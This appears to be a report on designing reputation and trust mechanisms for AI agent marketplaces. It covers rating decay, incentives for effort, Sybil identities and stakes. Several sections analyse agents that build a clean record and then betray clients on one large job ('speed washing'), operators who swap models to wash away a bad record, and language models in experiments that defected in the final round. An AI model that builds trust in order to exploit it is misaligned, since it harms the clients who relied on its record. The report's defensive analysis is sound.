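Software changes at a definite moment, when its operator installs a new version, whereas a restaurant may change at any time without anyone recording it. A platform could therefore use software updates to decide what to forget. Under Mittal's proposal for AI agents, earlier evidence would expire when an operator replaces the model behind an agent, and the agent would have to prove itself again. Claims about its performance would also expire after a set time, such as 30 days.

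Suppose an agent has done 10,000 jobs and failed on 1% of them. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model that fails on 10%. After 69 more jobs, a full record would still show a failure rate of about 1.1%, while a record with a half-life of 69 jobs would show 5.5%. If the platform had dropped the old jobs from the record at the switch, clients would see about seven failures in 69 jobs, which is close to the true rate. Under the same policy, if the operator had never switched, the agent could have kept all 10,000 jobs on its record.

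So expiry by event is better in both cases if the platform knows about the change, but often it won't. Mittal points out that a provider can silently swap the model behind an unchanged advertisement, and an operator with an excellent record has a strong reason to do so. New instructions or tools can also change an agent's behaviour just as much as a new model can. Expiry by time works even when nobody reports a change, so it is a useful backup.

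An operator with a bad record has the opposite incentive, because if every new version starts with an empty record, a trivial update erases its failures. This amounts to resetting its identity while keeping the same name. A platform could prevent this by expiring only the good entries, or by separating mistakes from misconduct. A new model may well fix a tendency to make arithmetic errors, but if the operator used the agent to steal, the theft is evidence about the operator, who hasn't changed.

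Frequent updates would also hurt honest operators. An agent that does ten jobs a day and gets a new model every month never has more than about 300 jobs on its record, so clients can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. Its operator might put off a safety fix to avoid losing the record.

Testing could replace some of the lost evidence. In Mittal's scheme, clients can give an agent tasks whose answers they already know. An independent tester can also run a public benchmark and publish a signed transcript that others can reproduce. Thousands of test tasks might take hours, while the same number of real jobs could take years. But tests are better evidence of competence than of honesty, and Mittal's proposal is purely theoretical.

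### How fast should a record fade to keep an agent trying?

So far, this report has treated an agent's reliability as a fixed property that the record reveals. But reliability often depends on effort, such as checking an invoice twice before paying it, and an agent may make less effort once clients have made up their minds about it.

Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model describes how this happens. A manager's output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability. Employers pay in advance for the output they expect. Extra effort raises output, and employers attribute some of the increase to ability, so they pay more later. Employers know managers do this and allow for it, but a manager who made less effort than expected would look less able.

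Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected several errors in Holmström's algebra and found that the results still broadly held. In the corrected model, if the first result counts as much as the employers' initial beliefs and the discount factor δ is 0.9, one extra unit of effort raises the manager's discounted future pay by 1.56 in the first period, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.08 in the hundredth. That unit is worth 1 to the employer, so the manager works too hard at first and too little later on.

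The manager's effort declines because each new result changes the employers' estimate less than the last. Heinsalu adds that effort falls to zero only if even a little of it is a burden. Otherwise, the manager keeps making whatever effort is no burden.

Effort can last if the manager's ability keeps changing, because employers then have to keep learning about it. If employers keep a share *m* of their old estimate when a new result arrives, an extra unit of effort raises the manager's future pay by δ(1 − *m*)/(1 − δ*m*) in the long run.

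| Share of the old estimate kept (*m*) | Half-life of a result, in rounds | Reward for effort at δ = 0.9 | Reward for effort at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

This conflicts with the need for proof. A client who has seen 30,000 clean jobs has almost nothing left to learn about the agent, so in Holmström's model the agent gains almost nothing by taking care over the next one. But the model assumes that a bad result is mostly bad luck. If clients instead see a single failure as proof that the agent can't be trusted, as in the models with commitment types, a long clean record gives the agent more to lose. The conflict is therefore worst for ordinary carelessness, which clients can easily mistake for bad luck.

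A platform can't solve this just by making scores fade faster. In the table, results lose their value because ability itself changes. If ability is stable, clients know that a fast-fading score is a poor guide to it and rely less on the score, which also weakens the reward for effort.

*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2016) works out which weighting of past results gets the most effort from an agent when clients understand how the rating works. The incentive is stronger when the rating is a good guide to ability, when today's effort counts for a lot in ratings the agent cares about, and when the rating has little noise.

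The best rating is the sum of two parts. Hörner and Lambert describe one part as reflecting the rater's beliefs about the agent and the other as reflecting the agent's own preferences. Let ρ be the agent's discount rate, so that a high ρ means an impatient agent, and let κ be the speed at which old results lose their value as evidence. Time is in units that make ability drift back towards its average at a rate of 1. If the platform has only one kind of result and shows clients only the current rating, a result of age *t* gets a weight proportional to

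e^(−κ*t*) + √ρ · (1 − √ρ)/(κ − √ρ) · e^(−ρ*t*).

The first term is the weighting that best estimates current ability, much like the one in the Yelp study. The second term fades at the agent's discount rate. A patient agent cares about ratings far into the future, so the platform can spread the reward for today's effort over a long period.

Suppose time is measured in years, κ = 2 and the agent discounts the future at 10% a year (ρ = 0.1). A three-year-old result should then count for about 9% as much as a new one, compared with about 0.25% in a rating meant only to estimate ability. To keep a patient agent trying, the platform should give weight to its past work long after that work has stopped being informative.

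For an agent that discounts the future faster than its ability changes (ρ above 1), the second term is negative. In one of Hörner and Lambert's examples, with ρ = 14 and κ = 15, good work counts against the agent once it is more than about five weeks old, if time is again measured in years. The rating then works like a sales target based on last year's figures, because good results raise the future standard. The published version of *Motivational Ratings* says that more effort "may adversely affect some (but not all) future ratings".

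Clients can undo this design if they see all the earlier ratings as well as the current one. When ratings are public in this way, the second term fades at rate √ρ instead of ρ, so its half-life for the patient agent falls from about seven years to just over two. If the platform has only one kind of result, the second term is zero in Hörner and Lambert's formulas, and the best public rating is the best estimate of the agent's current ability. The speed of forgetting that is best for accuracy would therefore also be best for effort in a public trust record built on client ratings alone.

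Publishing more kinds of evidence can even reduce effort. Hörner and Lambert give an example with two measures, one that depends only on effort and one that depends only on ability. If clients see both and pay only for ability, effort can't improve the agent's reputation, so the agent makes none. If clients see only the sum of the two measures, the agent has a reason to try. Similarly, a marketplace that published an agent's benchmark results next to its job ratings might weaken the agent's reason to take care.

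The agents in these models choose only how hard to work. They can't steal, and they never leave. To use the formulas, a platform would need to know how fast its agents change, which it could estimate from ratings as Dai and colleagues did. Where the second term matters, the platform would also need to know how heavily each operator discounts the future. This discount rate is much harder to find out, and it can change suddenly if the operator decides to leave.

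## What can an agent gain by waiting for one large prize?

An operator that plans to steal once and leave has good reason to run an excellent agent until then. If old records are forgotten, the agent must keep working to maintain its score, but clients pay for that work.

### Why waiting can cost nothing

Suppose the bookkeeping agent from the first section works on a platform where ratings have a half-life of 20 jobs. Its evidence can never exceed the equivalent of about 29 jobs, and it reaches 95% of that after about 86 jobs. From then on, each new job only replaces evidence that has faded. Even if only $5 of each $20 fee is profit, the agent earns $430 while it builds up its score and $5 a job while it maintains it. Waiting costs the agent only the extra money it could have earned doing something else, which is nothing if bookkeeping is its best honest work.

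Decay stops an agent that builds up a score and then sits idle until a large job appears. But software can keep its score up by taking small jobs for years while it waits.

Forgetting may even shorten the wait. With a full record, an agent with 400 good jobs stands out from one with 86. With a half-life of 20 jobs, their Beta scores are nearly equal, at 0.968 and 0.967. If clients offer their largest jobs to the agents with the best scores, an agent can be a candidate for one after 86 jobs instead of 400. At δ = 0.99, a $50,000 prize is worth about $900 today if it is 400 jobs away and about $21,000 if it is 86 away.

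When the prize arrives, the agent can lose at most its later income through a bad rating. Suppose the whole $20 fee is profit and clients would never hire the agent again. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, its later income is worth $1,980. That income would outweigh $50,000 only if δ were above 0.9996.

An agent can also do harm that can't be undone, such as publishing a client's trade secrets or deleting its only backups. Later clients can see the bad rating, but it doesn't help the client who was harmed. If the operator wanted to do damage rather than make money, it may not care about lost fees at all.

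### Keeping a reputation or cashing it in

Gatta and colleagues model an agent's choice between preserving its reputation and cashing it in. The reputation's level and maturity determine v, the value clients entrust to the agent each round. An honest agent earns a fee, f, on each dollar of v. A dishonest one takes a share θ of v, then either continues with a damaged reputation or starts again under a new name.

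The simplest comparison leaves out what happens after the theft. If v stays the same, honest fees are worth f·v/(1 − δ) in total, and the theft is worth θ·v. Suppose clients entrust the agent with $10,000 a round, the fee is 5% and the agent can steal everything (θ = 1). At δ = 0.9, the fees are worth $5,000, so stealing $10,000 pays better. At δ = 0.99, the fees are worth $50,000, so honesty pays better. The fees and the theft are worth the same at δ = 0.95.

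The size of the reputation makes no difference here, because v multiplies both sides. It matters once the agent can start again. If reputation changes very slowly, the gain from stealing instead of staying honest is

[θ − f/(1 − δ)]·v + (value of the new identity) − (cost of restarting).

When θ is greater than f/(1 − δ), each extra dollar that clients entrust to the agent adds more to what it could steal than to the honest income it would give up by stealing, so the temptation to steal rises with reputation; otherwise, the temptation falls as reputation grows.

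The table shows the results of Gatta and colleagues' formulas for an agent that charges a 5% fee and can steal everything clients entrust to it. Clients entrust $100 a round to a new identity.

| | Restarting is free | Restarting costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | Always steals | Steals if it holds more than $910 |
| δ = 0.99 | Steals if it holds less than $2,475 | Never steals |

The agent that steals only above $910 would look honest while its reputation was small. The patient agent with free restarts is dangerous instead because it can steal $100 under a new name in every round, which earns it more than honest fees unless it already has a large reputation.

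These formulas hold only for slow updating, which in this model means slow forgetting. Gatta and colleagues compared them with full numerical solutions in which each new result replaced between 0.1% and 20% of the old reputation, equivalent to half-lives from 693 rounds down to three. At the slowest rate, the formulas and the full solutions gave almost the same result for when the agent would steal. At faster rates the results differed more, and temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation. The comparison tests the formulas' accuracy and doesn't identify the half-life that best prevents theft.

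Gatta and colleagues also compared letting an agent keep its identity after a theft with making it start again. Keeping its identity lowers its score but preserves the maturity of its record, while starting again erases both. Forcing a restart generally left fewer combinations of score and maturity at which stealing was profitable. But a restart is a weaker penalty on a platform with a short half-life, because a newcomer can rebuild a reputation quickly.

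### Saving a betrayal for the right job

An agent may handle hundreds of small jobs before a huge one arrives. *Variable temptations and black mark reputations* (Aperjis, Zeckhauser and Miao, 2014) studies an agent whose gain from betrayal varies at random from one encounter to the next. Only the agent knows the size of each gain. Clients see the number of betrayals on its record and stop trusting it when that number reaches a cut-off. The agent's best plan is to betray a client only when the gain exceeds a threshold that depends on how much future trust it would lose.

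Suppose an agent earns 1 from each honest job, has a 99% chance of surviving to the next round, and loses all future work after one betrayal. If every temptation is small, its future work is worth 99, so it would resist any gain up to 99. Now suppose one encounter in 1,000 offers a gain of 2,500. The chance at that prize raises the value of the agent's future to about 315, so it now resists gains up to that amount but takes the 2,500.

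The prospect of the prize thus makes the agent more honest on ordinary jobs. A client who saw it pass up a gain of 200 could safely trust it with another 200, but would have no evidence that it would pass up 2,500. Sobel's informant behaves similarly, telling the truth until the stakes are high enough.

Aperjis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, clients can tolerate at least as many betrayals when temptations vary more around the same average, because the agent has more to gain by saving its betrayals for the best opportunities. However, in their model the client loses the same amount from each betrayal, no matter how much the agent gains. If the client's loss grows with the prize, tolerating these betrayals could lead to very large losses.

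Short exclusions may keep clients willing to trust an agent without making it very honest. Suppose gains are spread evenly between 0 and 30, the agent has a 98% chance of surviving each round, and clients need only a 50% chance that it will be honest. Four rounds of exclusion are then enough to sustain trust, according to Aperjis and colleagues' formula. The agent would be honest about 54% of the time under that rule, and always under permanent exclusion.

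They also tried records that forget betrayals at random or miss some of them. In one example, a permanent count that excluded agents after three betrayals gave clients an average payoff of 0.28 per round. A forgetful record that was at least as good for the agent gave clients no more than 0.087. Clients did worse with forgetful records of this kind in every example they tried, but they only conjecture that this holds in general.

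### The price of a new name

Bad ratings deter an agent even less if it can easily abandon them. *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1998) studies a large population of players who meet at random, sometimes make mistakes and can change their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from players with established reputations. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. This treatment harms honest newcomers as well as returning cheats.

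Dues deter theft only if they are worth at least as much as an established agent could steal. With the values used earlier for deterrence, deterring a theft worth 20 honest jobs would require every newcomer to work 23 rounds unpaid. Dues large enough to deter the $50,000 theft would keep out every honest bookkeeping agent, because at δ = 0.99 a lifetime of $20 jobs is worth only $2,000.

New names cost very little in some markets for AI agents. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for identifying and rating agents on public blockchains, which are shared databases that no single operator controls. Anyone can register an agent in its Identity Registry. A Reputation Registry stores clients' feedback, and a Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

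A client can revoke a rating, but the original entry stays on the blockchain. Any forgetting therefore has to happen in the scores that other people calculate from those entries. Owners can also transfer their agents' identities, so a thief could buy a long record instead of waiting to build one.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They looked for Sybils, which are multiple identities that one party controls.

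| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of making or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

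*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) explains that the flags are based on reviewers' accounts receiving their first money from the same source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. The low cost of faking a rating is firmer evidence of the problem. At these prices, one fake rating a day for a year would cost about $20 on Ethereum and $1 on Base, so the decay of old ratings would do little to deter a fraudster.

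The standard's designers intended security to be "proportional to value at risk", with ratings for small jobs and stronger checks for important ones. But Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed Validation Registry on the main networks, so the registries offered little protection for the important jobs that a waiting agent would most want.

### Can a bad rating punish a language model?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that names that are easy to obtain are only part of the problem. They list eight conditions that reputation needs, including a lasting identity, consistent behaviour and an agent that loses something when its reputation is damaged. An operator can silently change an agent's model, instructions or tools. It can also edit the agent's memory, copy a trusted agent or discard a distrusted one.

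Hu and colleagues use the term "speed washing" for a fast version of the waiting agent's plan. An agent completes many small jobs at machine speed, builds a good record within hours, and then exploits it on one valuable job. A short half-life offers little protection because all the good ratings are recent.

Hu and colleagues also doubt that punishment can change a language model's behaviour. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed while it is in use. It can discuss a punishment in its current context, but it retains nothing about the punishment once the operator clears that context. The researchers conclude that deterrence fails because the agent carries no expectations from one session to the next.

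This conclusion is too strong. An agent can take a future loss into account without having suffered one, as long as the loss appears in its instructions or memory. Some of the language models in the previous experiments cooperated until the announced last round and then defected, which suggests they could plan around future consequences. An operator that loses income also has a reason to replace or retrain the agent, even if the agent learns nothing.

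Hu and colleagues accept that the operators of today's commercial services can face consequences. They expect operators to become harder to reach as agents hire other agents, and some agents may eventually have no human owner. Their argument is convincing for those cases, but less convincing for a company that wants to run the same service for years. They also acknowledge that a reputation system worked in a simulation where agents kept stable identities and configurations.

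### Limiting what the agent can take

If a later bad rating can't deter the theft, a platform can limit how much money the agent controls. At δ = 0.99, permanent exclusion costs the bookkeeping agent $1,980, so a limit below that would make theft unprofitable for an agent that planned to stay. If exclusion lasted only 23 jobs, the limit would have to be about $400. An agent about to leave would still steal, but it couldn't take more than the limit.

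The limit has to cover everything the agent holds at one time. If 100 clients each entrust it with $400, it can steal $40,000 before the first complaint arrives. The limit also has to cover all of an operator's identities together, or the operator can divide the theft among them.

Zhang and colleagues' system, AgentValve, addresses both problems by treating trust as a limited capacity for payments. Agents extend capacity to one another, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust between the payer and the recipient has enough. The payment reserves that capacity until the payer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback releases it, and negative feedback permanently uses it up.

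Suppose honest agents extend only two links, each with a capacity of $10, to a group of dishonest agents. The honest agents can never have more than $20 of their payments at risk from the group, however many identities it creates. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the calculated limit.

But a waiting agent can raise its limit by honestly completing paid jobs. AgentValve also limits only payments, so it can't stop an agent from misusing a client's passwords or data after receiving a small fee.

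This protection also burdens honest agents. A common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 to authorise, which is minor on a $20 job but prohibitive on a one-cent request for data. A newcomer must pay for its first link, and an honest agent may have to turn down a large job because it lacks capacity. A malicious client can also use up honest agents' capacity with false complaints. AgentValve limits this damage in proportion to what the attacker has paid honest agents. If chains can have at most four links, the attacker can destroy up to $3 of capacity between honest agents for each dollar it has paid them.

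### Stakes, delayed payment and liable owners

A stake is money that an agent deposits and loses if someone proves it cheated. Like the warrants in the simulated marketplace, it can deter theft even on the last job. In the earlier example with a 5% fee and δ = 0.9, a stake worth half the money entrusted would deter an agent that expected to keep working, if we ignore what it could earn after a restart. On the agent's last job, the stake would have to be 95% of the money entrusted, because the agent could earn only one more fee honestly.

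Gatta and colleagues' numerical results generally support requiring stakes. In one example, an agent could steal 70% of the value entrusted to it and earned a 6% fee for honest work. Raising the stake from zero to 30% of that value eventually eliminated every reputation level at which theft was profitable.

The stake ties up money that the agent could use elsewhere. At 5% interest, holding a $50,000 stake costs $2,500 a year, while an agent that did 400 bookkeeping jobs a year would earn $8,000 in fees. Gatta and colleagues find that larger stakes also lead honest agents to put less effort into quality, because the cost of the stake makes extra business less profitable. They warn that a very large stake could backfire if holding it cost more than the agent earned in fees. An honest agent could also lose its stake if whoever settles disputes makes a mistake.

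Delayed payment is cheaper when the agent can steal only its own fee. ERC-8183, another proposed Ethereum standard described by Gatta and colleagues, holds the client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. This would protect a client who pays in advance for a report that never arrives. Withholding the bookkeeping agent's $20 fee would not protect the $50,000, but the client could put that money in escrow and have the evaluator release it directly to the suppliers.

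Delaying payment makes honest agents wait for their money too. An agent that does ten $20 jobs a day and waits 30 days for payment is owed about $6,000 at any time. The delay also has to be long enough for the client to discover the harm. If a hidden fault appeared after a year, a 30-day delay would not have stopped the agent from being paid.

Holding an owner liable can put more at risk than the agent's fees or stake. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI agents would run and humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, so a victim could still sue it after the agent had abandoned its online name. This works only if the entity has assets or the law can reach its owners.

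Identity checks and legal registration would add costs for honest operators and take away their anonymity. Friedman and Resnick consider a general ban on anonymity impractical and often undesirable. They propose using encryption to limit each person to one free pseudonym that can't be replaced. They also consider entry fees, which let clients trust newcomers immediately but exclude honest participants who expect to earn little.

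### What forgetting adds when trust sets the limit

Forgetting can help if the platform entrusts more money to agents with more good evidence. Suppose an agent may hold $50 for each job's worth of good evidence. The table shows how this limit grows if the agent never defects.

| Rule for good entries | After 100 jobs | After 400 jobs | After 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing forgotten | $5,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 |
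| Half-life of 100 jobs | $3,620 | $6,790 | $7,240 |
| Half-life of 20 jobs | $1,420 | $1,470 | $1,470 |

With a half-life of 20 jobs, the agent gains almost nothing by waiting beyond the first 100 jobs. The limit also stays below the $1,980 that permanent exclusion would cost the agent at δ = 0.99. But the platform could get the same protection by keeping the full record and setting a fixed limit of $1,500. Clients would still have all the evidence about the agent's competence.

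When entries fade with time, an idle identity gradually loses its right to hold money, which doesn't happen under a fixed limit. An old account is therefore less valuable to a thief who buys it, and an operator with 50 identities in reserve has to keep all of them working. This makes the reserve more expensive only if ratings require genuine jobs and those jobs pay less than the operator could earn elsewhere.

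The earlier argument for remembering defections longer than good conduct also applies here. If clients took the agent back after 23 jobs, it would lose only about $400 in income from a theft, so stealing the full $1,470 would be profitable. To prevent that, the platform would have to cut the allowance for each job's worth of evidence from $50 to less than $14.
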